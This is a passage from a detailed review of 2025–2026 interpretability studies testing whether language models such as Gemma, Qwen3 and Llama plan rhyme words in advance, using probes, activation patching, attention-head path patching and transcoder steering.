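which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Its target is the rhyme word that the model went on to write. The researchers counted how often this word was among the probe's five best guesses and, separately, how often the probe's guess rhymed.

A control experiment used ordinary text from the Pile, where the probe had to predict the token k places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and at k = 8 the probe did no better than guessing from token frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the newline on average, but the probe at the newline predicted it far more accurately than the control probe predicted tokens at k = 8.

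This control is less informative than it looks, because a rhyme word is much easier to predict than an arbitrary token. A probe that can read "fright" from the activations can guess "night" before the model has selected a rhyme. Comparing positions within the couplet is more useful. Probes at the last word and the newline did clearly better than probes at the first tokens of the second line, although those tokens are closer to the rhyme. If the models only accumulated information about the ending as the line went on, probes at the later tokens should have done better.

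The researchers measured how this changes with model size by taking the difference in accuracy between the newline and the first token of the second line, at the layer where it was largest. In Gemma 3, the difference rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the margins of error included zero for every model up to 8B, but the largest model in each family showed a clear difference. Choosing the layer with the largest difference exaggerates it, because the newline will do better at some layer by chance. This could account for part of the 0.11, but 0.38 is too large to be explained this way.

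Ma and Rui call such a signal only "planning-compatible", because attention heads may copy the sound of "fright" to the newline without any later computation using it from that position.

### From "fright" to "fear"

The patching tests use pairs of prompts that differ in one word. In one pair, the first prompt contains the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the second replaces "fright" with "fear". In both, the next line begins "and hoped that". The researchers copy the vector at one token and one layer from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, then check whether the finished line rhymes with "fear".

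Without a patch, a good continuation would be "and hoped that dawn would end the night". In a published example with a patch at the last word, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

The other four pairs are doom/dread, bliss/joy, dark/night and grief/pain. The words in each pair are close in meaning, so a new rhyme is unlikely to come from a change of topic. The model finished each prompt 20 times, so every test has 100 lines.

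The prompts already contain the first words of the second line, so this test can show whether a patch changes how the line ends, but not whether the model would have opened the line differently.

In one version of the test, the researchers replaced the vectors at every layer at once. The table shows the share of lines that used the second prompt's rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
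|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | **85%** | **67%** |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the opening words of the second line never produced the new rhyme in any model, so no model seems to have carried the rhyme into the second line by that point.

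The 95% interval for the 67% rate in Gemma 3 27B is 57% to 75%, but that assumes the 100 lines are independent, when lines from the same pair resemble each other. For the single-layer tests, Ma and Rui resampled whole pairs instead. The best single layer at the newline gave 63%, with an interval of 48% to 78%, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. An interval based on only five pairs is also rough. We therefore don't know the rate precisely, but no plausible error would close the gap between 67% and the rates in the other thirteen models.

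The researchers write that Gemma 3 27B is the only model whose interval at the newline excludes zero, but the intervals for the three Qwen3 models at 7% also exclude it, running from 3% to 14%. I would not read anything into the 7%, because a few lines will hit the second rhyme by accident, and one of the three is the 0.6B model, which followed the patch at the last word in just 1% of lines.

The researchers also checked that the effect depends on the patched word and not on damage to the activations. They replaced the last word's vector with zeros, or with one from a sentence about the weather. The new rhyme almost never appeared with either replacement, while a real patch for the fright/fear pair produced it 96% of the time in Gemma 3 27B and 90% in Qwen3 32B at the best layer. They ran these controls only at the last word. For the newline, the most useful comparison is patching the comma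 just before it, which had almost no effect in Gemma 3 27B.

### What the last-word column measures

The high figures for the last word follow almost automatically from the design, so they are not strong evidence of planning. The two prompts differ only in that word. Once its vectors at every layer come from the "fear" run, all the later tokens receive nearly the same information as in an ordinary run on the "fear" prompt. The figures therefore mainly measure how often the model rhymes.

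This reading fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that Qwen3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time without any intervention, which is close to the 63% with the patch at the last word. The smallest Qwen3 models, which rhyme badly, also have the lowest figures here.

Even a complete switch to the second prompt makes Gemma 3 27B produce the new rhyme in only about 85% of lines, so the 67% from patching the newline alone is about four fifths of the rate from a full switch. In Llama 3 70B, patching the newline gives 2%, compared with 75% for the full switch.

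### The handoff near layer 30

Patching one layer at a time shows where the effect shifts from the last word to the newline, which Ma and Rui call a handoff. In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, a patch at the last word works well in the early layers and then loses most of its effect around layer 30. A patch at the newline starts to work at about the same depth and peaks at 63% in layer 33.

The crossover makes sense if the model copies the rhyme from the last word to the newline at around layer 30. If a patch puts "fear" at the last word at layer 10, the model later copies its sound to the newline, and the line rhymes with "fear". At layer 40 the same patch comes too late, because the newline already has the sound of "fright". The order is reversed for patches at the newline. At layer 10 there is little to replace, and the model adds the sound of "fright" afterwards, whereas a patch at layer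 33 replaces the sound already copied there.

Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B show no such crossover. In both, patches at the last word work throughout the model's depth, and patches at the newline do almost nothing at any layer.

The researchers repeated the comparison in these three large models with steering vectors, using ten rhyme sounds, 100 training lines for each, and a multiplier of 1.5. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the newline between layers 30 and 40 produced the chosen rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines. It had no useful effect in the other two models. This result appears only in an appendix, but it is important because it shows that the handoff is not specific to five word pairs. A separate team, using its own couplets, also came close to directly reproducing the newline steering that Maar and colleagues reported for the same model.

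### Five attention heads

To find the heads that do the copying, the researchers first patched heads at the newline one at a time, between layers 27 and 45, but none had an effect. They then ranked the heads by their attention weight from the newline to the last word. Three stood out, with weights of about 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95. The researchers then patched the top heads together.

Patching the top one, two or three heads still had almost no effect, but patching the top five made 46% of lines take the new rhyme. This is probably because the heads carry overlapping copies of the sound, so replacing only a few leaves most copies with the original rhyme.

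A head's output in the "fear" run could still contain information from somewhere other than the last word. To exclude this, the researchers used two-stage path patching:

1. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's vector taken from the "fear" run, and recorded what each head then wrote at the newline.
2. They ran the untouched "fright" prompt again and inserted the recorded outputs at the newline.

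In the second run the last word is "fright" at every layer, so a rhyme with "fear" can only have come through the chosen heads and the newline. Patching the five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, now produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, which is 90% of the 63% that the researchers got by replacing the newline's whole vector at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads or the MLP layers at the newline instead produced it in 0% of lines.

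The number five is approximate. Sets of five to nine heads all gave between 44% and 57%, and the rate fell to 32% with fifteen. The stricter test unexpectedly recovered more than the simple one, which probably reflects the small number of pairs. The interval around the 90% extends past 100%. The test does establish the route, from the last word through a small group of heads to the newline.

The two heads that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B perform the next step, carrying the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. Together, the two studies describe both steps, though in different models.

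### What a zero at the newline leaves open

When the researchers patch only the newline, the last word of the first line keeps its original sound, and tokens in the second line can attend to both. A model that uses both would then have conflicting information about the rhyme, and might follow the last word. A rate of zero therefore shows that the newline cannot override the last word, but doesn't rule out that the model also uses the newline.

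Blocking attention, as Maar and colleagues did in Gemma 3 27B, avoids this problem. That model still rhymed well when it could not attend to the newline, so it does not strictly need the copy there, even though changing the copy usually changes the rhyme. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model normally reads the newline or responds to it only after a patch. Late patches at the last word fail, which suggests that it normally reads the newline. Repeating the newline patch in Llama or Qwen3 with attention to the last word blocked would show whether those models can use the newline at all.

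### A plan, or a later look-up

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, while Ma and Rui find a planning site at the newline in one model of fourteen. Their measurements hardly conflict, but they disagree about what it means that intervening at the last word can change the rhyme. Both teams can change it this way in most models. Both can also change it by intervening at the newline in Gemma 3 27B, but this has little effect in Qwen3 or Llama.

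The activations at "fright" can be read as a plan. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as a representation at an earlier token that encodes properties of a later one. The activations contain the sound "-ight", which is a property of the coming word "night", and changing them changes both the rhyme and some of the words before it.

On the other reading, the activations at "fright" only represent that word, as any model that reads text must represent the words in it. A model that improvised its rhymes would also follow a patch there, because it would look back at "fright" when producing a rhyme. Ma and Rui favour this reading when they write that the other thirteen models "condition on the rhyme word".

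But their own definition does not support the distinction. They call a place a causally active planning site if replacing its vector redirects the rhyme, and by that standard the last word qualifies in most of their models. The same doubt applies to the newline in Gemma 3 27B. Heads that give nearly all their attention to "fright" may just copy its sound two tokens along, which would not mean the model had chosen a rhyming word. In Claude, by contrast, the features at the newline stood for specific words, "rabbit" and "habit". Ma and Rui therefore replicate the claim that the newline controls the rhyme, but they do not test whether a planned word is present there or whether the plan shapes the line.

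In the regeneration test, all 23 models wrote lines that led towards the right sound more often than chance. A model that looked back at the rhyme only when writing the last word could not do this, except where the couplet's topic favoured the rhyme. But a model could look back three or four tokens before the end and still produce "sun and rain", so the useful question is how early it reads the sound.

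An experiment could measure this by combining the two studies' methods. The researcher would block attention from the second line to the last word and the newline, and restore it only from a chosen token onwards. The model would finish the line, and the regeneration test would then show how well the wording leads up to the rhyme. Suppose that the blocked tokens are the first half of the line:

- If the model prepares for the rhyme from the start, the regeneration rate should fall, even though the line still rhymes.
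- If the model looks up the sound late, the rate should stay about the same.

Blocking the last word also hides part of the first line's meaning, so the experiment would need a control that blocks another word of similar importance. Neither team ran this experiment. Maar and colleagues blocked attention throughout the second line, which removes both an early plan and a late look-up.

Testing whether a model has planned a particular word would require a different experiment. Two first lines could both end in "tight", with one suggesting "night" and the other "light". If patching between them changed which word the model wrote, the sound of "tight" could not explain the change. The closest existing experiment is Maar and colleagues' attempt to steer between "night" and "light".

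Until someone runs such tests, control from the last word adds little to the behavioural evidence for the universal claim.

### Size, family and tokens

Size alone does not explain why Gemma 3 27B differs. Llama 3.1 70B has more than twice as many parameters, rhymes well, and shows a clear probe signal at the newline, yet patching there changes only 2% of its lines. Maar and colleagues could steer at the newline in Gemma 2 9B, which is smaller than Gemma 3 12B, which scored zero in this test.

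Size may still matter within a family. In Gemma 3, the effect is absent at 12B and strong at 27B. In Gemma 2, it is present at 9B. Jacopin later patched the newline in the 2B model and changed only 11 of 1,260 rhymes, compared with 4 without a patch. The effect seems to appear above a certain size that differs between the two generations, but the evidence for Gemma 2 combines two methods, and there are only a few sizes to compare.

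Both models with a strong newline effect come from Google, and the families also split text differently. Qwen3 and Llama 3 treat a comma and the line break after it as one token, while Gemma 3 has a separate token for each:

| Family | Tokens at the end of the first line |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, Llama 3 | "fright", then comma and newline together |
| Gemma 3 | "fright", then comma, then newline |

A separate newline token is not enough for a model to store the rhyme there, because the smaller Gemma 3 models split the text in the same way and show no effect. It might still make the newline a more convenient place to store a rhyme, since the token is the same whatever punctuation comes before it. The lack of a separate token doesn't seem to explain the results for the other model families. The first lines that Maar and colleagues print end without a comma, so the newline is separate from any punctuation,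 but steering there still had no pronounced effect in Qwen3 or Llama.

The remaining possibility is something about how Google designs or trains its larger Gemma models. Ma and Rui list this as an open question, and two models with positive results are too few to answer it.

### Does the Qwen3 steering result conflict?

In the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3, Hanna and Ameisen moved about 40% of lines to a new rhyme by changing features at the end of the first line. Patching the newline moved 2% and 7% in the same two models. The results most likely differ because Hanna and Ameisen changed the last word instead of the newline. Patching the last word moved 53% and 63% of lines. Their lower rate is unsurprising, since a patch transfers everything at that token and the features only part of it.

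The two studies also agree about the mechanism. If a model retrieves the sound only well into the second line, as Hanna and Ameisen found, then patches at the last word of the first line should have an effect through most of its layers, and patches at the newline should have no effect. Both are true of Qwen3.

But the two teams' prompts differ, so it would also be worth patching each token after the last word in Hanna and Ameisen's format.

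## April to September 2026: a replication claimed, corrected and tested again

Ma and Rui did not use transcoders, but the original experiment on Claude depended on one. Éric Jacopin of Cosmic AI in France tried to repeat that experiment's position test, in which Lindsey and colleagues moved an intervention from token to token. He worked alone with one consumer graphics card, using publicly available cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on models of at most 2.6 billion parameters.

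In April 2026 he presented his first results as a replication. In July he added a note that changed their meaning, and in September he published a larger study with harder tests and mostly negative results.

### One effective position

The April paper's main experiment used the base version of Gemma 2 2B and a CLT with about 426,000 features. The prompt was four lines of verse, with the last word of the fourth line missing. The third line was "She wandered in the dark about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage", so a good ending would rhyme with "about".

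Lindsey and colleagues had found their features by tracing "rabbit" back through an attribution graph. Jacopin instead started from the vector d that each feature adds to the residual stream, and labelled the feature with the vocabulary word whose vector, u, pointed in the most similar direction. He kept the features whose label was an ordinary English word and used a pronouncing dictionary to group them by rhyme. This gave him 98 words in 35 rhyme groups.

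He then intervened at one token of the prompt at a time. He set two features for words ending in "-out" to −10 and a feature for "around" to +10, and measured the probability that "around" would come next. Without steering, that probability was about 5 in 100 million. Intervening at one token raised it to 0.457, and intervening at any other token left it about the same.

Plotted by position, the result is a flat line with a single spike, like the one for Claude. The plot for Llama 3.2 1B was similar. Jacopin was already confident in March, when the *Roadmap* (2026) for candle-mi, the software library he wrote for this work, listed "two successful replications" of the Claude test.

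He repeated the test on Gemma with 136 combinations of prompt and injected rhyme. In 95 of them, or 70%, the curve peaked at the same token, and he wrote that this matched the 70% reported for Claude. But the two figures measure different things. The Claude figure is the share of finished lines that ended in the injected word, whereas Jacopin counted the combinations in which the curve peaked at the expected token, however low the peak. The injected word reached a probability of 10% in only 9 of the 136 combinations.

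In the April paper, Jacopin also built a larger theory on this result. He proposed that transformers commit to a decision early and that no later layer corrects it, which he called prolepsis. To test whether a commitment can be undone, he first steered Gemma towards "around" and then added a feature for "back" in the last three layers, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose slightly, to 0.509, while "back" stayed below 1 in 50,000. He concluded that the commitment was irrevocable. Perhaps the "back" feature is just too weak when added so late. Adding it to the same three layers without steering towards "around" would have shown whether it is.

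### What the July note changed

The spike was at the prompt's last token, immediately before the missing word. In Claude, the effective token was the newline, and six more words followed it before "rabbit".

The difference matters because of how a model computes its next word. At the chosen token, the intervention changes the residual stream x to roughly

x′ = x + s · d(around) − s · d(-out)

where s is the steering strength and d(-out) is the sum of the vectors for the two "-out" features. At the last token of the prompt, the model calculates the scores for the next word from this same vector. Leaving aside the final rescaling and any changes that later layers make, the injected feature raises the score of "around" by

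s · d(around) · u(around)

Jacopin had selected the feature because these two vectors point in similar directions, so the product is bound to be positive. The rise from 5 in 100 million to 0.457 is a gain of nearly 17 in log odds. That gain is large but doesn't require a plan, since a model that improvised its rhymes would respond in the same way. The vector had no effect at the newline, where it can affect the rhyme only if attention heads carry it forward.

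The April paper had also reported that rhyme features were naturally active at the last token, which would have been some evidence of a plan, or at least of a choice. The result came from a programming error. A CLT reads the residual stream before each MLP layer, but Jacopin's code had given it the vectors from after the layer. Once he corrected this, three features that had shown values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36 were exactly zero.

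He confirmed which input was right by checking how well the CLT reproduced the MLP output with each. At layer 25, the correct input gave a cosine similarity of 0.945, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. With the wrong input, the CLT did worse than predicting zero. The steering results didn't depend on this part of the code, so the probability of 0.457 is unchanged.

The zeros change what "suppressing" the "-out" features meant, because setting an inactive feature to −10 adds a vector that pushes the model away from "about" rather than removing anything. Lindsey and colleagues showed that Claude was using a plan of its own by suppressing "rabbit" features that were already active, and Jacopin did not repeat that step in any of his experiments.

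Another detail in the April paper fits improvisation better than planning. Jacopin measured how his intervention changed the attention from heads at the end of the prompt to what he called the planning site. In this experiment the site was position 23, which should be the word "about", since the prompt's newlines are at positions 9, 17 and 25. In Gemma, a head in layer 21 changed most, from a weight of 0.32 to 0.27. A head in layer 17 gave the site more weight before the intervention, about 0.49, but changed less. To choose its rhyme at the last moment, a model would need heads like these that attend to "about" just before it writes the rhyme.

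### Seven combinations of model and transcoder

In the September study, Jacopin tested the claim that a plan is present separately from the claim about its position. He used four base models with open CLTs from two sources, the Hugging Face account mntss and the developer BlueLightAI. For each of the seven combinations of model and CLT, he tried eight steering strengths at every token of one prompt.

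| Model | CLT features | Prompt's rhyme → injected | Best strength | Highest probability | Times baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 (mntss) | -out → "around" | 25 | 0.48 | 9,974,880 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 (mntss) | -ee → "that" | 25 | 0.85 | 806,260 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 per layer (BlueLightAI) | -ation → "myself" | 25 | 0.009 | 33,860 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer (BlueLightAI) | -teen → -ation | 1 | 0.0000045 | 157 |
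| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer (BlueLightAI) | -teen → -ation | 5 | 0.0000018 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer (BlueLightAI) | -ation → "myself" | 10 | 0.0000015 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer (BlueLightAI) | -ation → "myself" | 2.5 | 0.0000008 | 3.8 |

Six of the seven curves peak at the last token of the prompt, and the seventh peaks one token earlier. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 older tests on Gemma and Llama. In 247 of them, the peak was at least ten times as high as the rest of the curve, and always at the last token. The claim that an intervention works at a single position therefore generalizes, although only the first two combinations in the table had effects large enough to change what the model writes.

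The claim that this position is the newline fails in every case. Each prompt contains three newlines, including one directly before the unfinished line, and intervening at any of them, at any strength, left the injected word at its baseline probability.

Jacopin tested whether a plan for the rhyme word is present at the newline by examining every feature active at the newlines, at two ordinary tokens in the middle of a line, and at the last token. He counted a feature as a possible plan if its vector pointed to the coming rhyme. In Gemma, 0.28% of the active features qualified at the ordinary tokens and none at the newlines. In Llama, 2.06% qualified at the ordinary tokens and 1.02% at the newlines. The Qwen3 models showed no meaningful difference.

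We can't conclude much from the count for Gemma because it is so small. With the mntss transcoders, only 179 to 390 features were active at each token, so 0.28% is about one feature. The search also covered only one prompt per combination and would have missed a plan whose features don't point to rhyme words.

It found one exception in Qwen3 1.7B, where two features for the prompt's own "-ation" rhyme were weakly active at newlines. Changing them there did not affect the injected word. They may be a trace of the rhyme that the model does not use, much like the information that Ma and Rui found with probes at the newline in several models.

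### Random features and random weights

Reviewers of an earlier version objected that a feature chosen for its effect on the output would work best right before the output, whether or not the model had made a decision there. For the three combinations with the largest effects, Jacopin tested this by replacing the injected feature with ten random features from the same layer, and then with ten random vectors of the same length.

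Random features also worked best at the last token. Each one tends to promote a particular word, and the probability of that word peaked there in all ten draws for Gemma, nine for Llama and six for Qwen3. The remaining draws had no peak. The position of the spike thus shows where a vector affects the output most, and it would be the same for features unrelated to rhyme.

The size of the effect depends on the feature. In Gemma, no random feature raised the probability of its own word above 0.000004, compared with 0.48 for "around". In Llama, the best random feature reached 0.003, compared with 0.85 for "that". In Qwen3, the chosen feature was only four times as strong as the best random one, so Jacopin does not count this combination as evidence.

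He had predicted that no random vector would make the target word more than ten times as likely. In Llama and Qwen3 many did, because almost any vector can raise the tiny baseline probability of a common word like "that". He then replaced the tenfold limit with a limit on the word's absolute probability, which never exceeded 0.00007 in 60 draws. The new limit is more sensible, but he set it after seeing the data.

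In another control, Jacopin applied the same features to a Gemma with random weights and to one in which he had shuffled the numbers within each set of trained weights. The largest effect was 3.5 times the baseline in the first and 99 times in the second, compared with nearly 10 million times in the trained model. This rules out the possibility that the software alone produces the spike. However, the test is easy to pass, because Jacopin had matched the features to the trained model's word vectors, and scrambling the weights also destroys those vectors.

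### Steering before the model writes a line

In all these tests the model had only one word left to write, which leaves little to plan. Jacopin therefore ended the prompts at the newline after the third line, intervened at that final token, and had the models write the entire fourth line.

In each run, he sampled 60 lines under each of four conditions: no steering, suppression only, injection only, and both. The 36 runs produced 8,640 lines. He also included a second CLT for Gemma, with 2.5 million features, because its features often stand for a single word, like those in Claude. The table compares the lines written without steering with those written under both suppression and injection.

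| Model and CLT | Injected word | Lines per condition | Steered lines that open with the word | Lines ending in its rhyme, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | around | 720 | 703 | 21 → 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | can | 720 | 366 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | that | 540 | 470 | 0 → 4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 16,000 per layer | myself | 180 | 1 | 0 → 2 |

On Gemma, steering towards "around" almost always made the model start the line with "around". A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in a rhyme for "about". The vector was strong enough to determine the next word, but its influence did not last until the rhyme six words later.

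The rise from 21 to 38 lines in the first row is weak evidence of success, because both counts include lines that end in "around" again. Without those lines, the counts are 17 and 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Jacopin goes further and says that steering removes genuine rhymes with "around" that Gemma would have written anyway. When he excludes lines in which "around" occurs before the last word, he counts 20 such rhymes without steering and 4 with it. This comparison is misleading because 703 of the 720 steered lines open with "around", so the rule discards nearly all of them before he counts any rhymes and leaves too few to show that steering removed any.

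He calculated that the experiment would have detected a success rate of 1.3% to 6.1%, depending on the combination. This calculation treats the lines as independent, but they come from at most four prompts, and lines from the same prompt resemble each other. Even so, the experiment would have detected a success rate anywhere near Claude's 70%.

The implications for planning are less clear. Jacopin's features make a model write a particular word next, and the model did that, whereas the "rabbit" features in Claude also respond to text about rabbits, and Claude used them for a word several tokens away. The choice of injected words is also a problem, because a line of verse rarely ends in "that" or "can", so even a model that plans its rhymes might not adopt them. In Qwen3, the intervention had almost no effect on any part of the line, so the Qwen3 row is not evidence against a plan.

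### Patching the newline in Gemma

Activation patching avoids the problem of choosing features. For this test, Jacopin wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He copied the newline's vector from one prompt into the other at every layer, then let Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line.

The new line followed the other prompt's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without a patch. If patching had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in eight. Replacing one layer at a time produced 10 such cases.

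Without a patch, Gemma rhymed with its own third line in only 357 of the 1,260 cases (28%), so a patch that switched it completely to the other rhyme would probably have succeeded only about that often. The patch's actual success rate is still close to zero by comparison. Jacopin left Llama out because it rhymed in at most 8% of cases on such prompts, so the finding is based on one model.

The newline's vectors in the two prompts had a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, and the patched line opened with the other prompt's last word 33 times, compared with 4 times without a patch. Gemma carries some information about the preceding word to the newline but does not appear to use it for the rhyme.

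Ma and Rui found the same pattern in thirteen of their fourteen models, and this result has the same limitation as theirs, because attention heads can still read the original last word. Jacopin's controls don't include a patch at that word, which would have shown how many rhymes the method can change in this model.

His controls do show that the patching worked as intended. Copying a prompt's own vector back into it changed nothing, and neither did patching a mid-line token that comes before the point where the two prompts differ. An earlier version of the code failed the second check, which led him to another error.

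Nainani and colleagues had used sparse autoencoders and found no planned rhyme word in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The patching result makes it less likely that they missed a plan at the newline because their autoencoders lacked the right feature. It is weaker evidence about a plan stored at the last word or spread over several tokens.

### One feature changes the result ten thousandfold

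Jacopin's comparisons of tools may be the most useful part of the study for other researchers, because some of his choices mattered more than any difference between the models.

The largest change came from swapping one injected feature for another. In Qwen3 0.6B with the smaller CLT, he first injected the feature that ranked highest for its rhyme group, which made the target word 3.5 times as likely. When he instead injected the feature whose vector was closest to the word "myself", the target word became 33,860 times as likely, though its probability rose only from about 3 in 10 million to 0.009. On the prompts that rhyme in "-teen", however, the broader rhyme-group feature worked about three times as well as the more specific one.

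The choice of CLT matters just as much, and having more features did not make a CLT better for steering. With the same model, target word and rule for choosing the feature, the CLT with 20,000 features per layer gave a ratio of 5.4, compared with 33,860 for the CLT with fewer features.

Jacopin concludes that the size of an effect depends on the transcoder, not the model. This pair of results supports his conclusion, but the rest of his table doesn't show which of the two is responsible, because all the mntss transcoders were for Gemma and Llama and all the BlueLightAI transcoders were for Qwen3. The weak results in Qwen3 could therefore come partly from the models themselves.

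The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one Qwen3 combination the effect shrank steadily as the strength increased, so the fixed value of 10 that Jacopin used in April would have understated it. According to him, Lindsey and colleagues gave no numerical strength for their position test, so anyone who repeats it has to guess. The importance of suppression also varied. When he only injected the new feature, he kept 96% of the effect in one Qwen3 combination, a third in another and a fourteenth in the last.

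Automatic selection of features doesn't remove the problem. Jacopin compared the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Llama with a set of per-layer transcoders, using the same rule to pick the five best features from each. At first the CLT features had almost no effect. After he corrected the rule to account for all the layers a feature writes to, the CLT features raised the target's probability by about 0.9. On Gemma, the automatic rule failed with both types of transcoder, even though the features he had picked by hand worked well.

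The surrounding software also affected the results. An update to the code that runs the models changed one probability for Llama from 0.777 to 0.687, although the model's weights were the same. The demonstration that comes with candle-mi gave a probability of 0.98 for "that" in one release and gives 0.69 in a later one. In another case, the code had mistakenly measured the probability of "self" instead of "myself".

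These results make single numbers from such experiments hard to interpret, though they don't cast doubt on the Claude experiment in particular. Someone testing only Qwen3 with the larger CLT would have reported that steering hardly works, while a test of only Gemma would have yielded a ten-million-fold effect. Jacopin recommends publishing the absolute probability and the baseline along with the ratio, and checking what the model writes. He also found that steering worked better in Qwen3 0.6B than in the 1.7B model, but he compared them only in combinations where the target's probability never exceeded 5 in a million. This is little evidence against the growth with model size that Hanna and Ameisen report.

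### Size, hidden plans and improvisation

Jacopin considers three explanations for his negative results. The models may be too small to plan rhymes, they may plan in a form that his features don't capture, or they may improvise. An earlier version of the September paper presented improvisation as a finding. After criticism from three reviewers for the BlackboxNLP workshop, he now says only that he did not "recover" the newline plan.

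The reviewers also improved the experiments. The first version of the line-writing test used one prompt and 20 lines per condition, too few to distinguish a success rate of zero from anything below 40%. Jacopin repeated it at the larger scale described above and only then noticed that the injected word was moving to the start of the line.

The explanation based on size is plausible but untested, because the study includes no model in which intervening at the newline works. Maar and colleagues could steer Gemma 2 9B at the newline, so it is an obvious model to test next. Running the same tests on it would show whether Jacopin's features can ever reveal a plan at the newline. The patching test would not require a transcoder.

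Improvisation is the simplest explanation for these results, but it must also be consistent with the regeneration test, which even the smallest models in Maar and colleagues' study passed. It is consistent if a model chooses its rhyme a few tokens before the end of the line instead of at the last word. The newline could then be as inactive as Jacopin found it.

In his search for hidden plans, Jacopin found features by what they write because, he says, no tool can draw attribution graphs for these CLTs on consumer hardware. But the library that Hanna and colleagues released in 2025, which he used to check his own code, draws graphs for Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. With a larger graphics card, a researcher could probably use it to trace a rhyme back through the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did, and then suppress any active features found at the newline. That would replicate their experiment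 much more closely than any of Jacopin's tests.

The prompts are few because small base models rarely rhyme. Gemma rhymed only 78% of the time even on the best of Jacopin's four-line prompts. Jacopin also did the work alone, and both papers are preprints. He has published the code, the data and each sampled line, and he found several of his own errors, including the one that overturned his first interpretation. Having someone else rerun the experiments with independently written code would still be valuable.

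### After September 2026

No further attempt to reproduce the rhyme finding seems to have appeared between October and December 2026, but researchers published related work on other kinds of text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) looks for information about coming events in stories and distinguishes finding this information with a probe from showing that it affects the story. It cites the rhyme experiments as evidence that an intervention's effects depend on the model and the position.

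*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies a model that processes images and text, is the closest in method. The researchers patched every text token at every layer and found that only two tokens could change the answer, a word naming a shape and a later colon. Patching the colon changed the answer in up to 78.6% of cases. The information that selects the answer is at the shape word around layer 20 and at the colon from layer 23 to layer 29. This shift resembles the handoff from the last word to the newline in Gemma 3 27B and suggests that transformers also pass information along this way in tasks other than rhyming. However, the answer is a single letter, so the experiment does not test whether a model builds a whole line to reach a chosen word.
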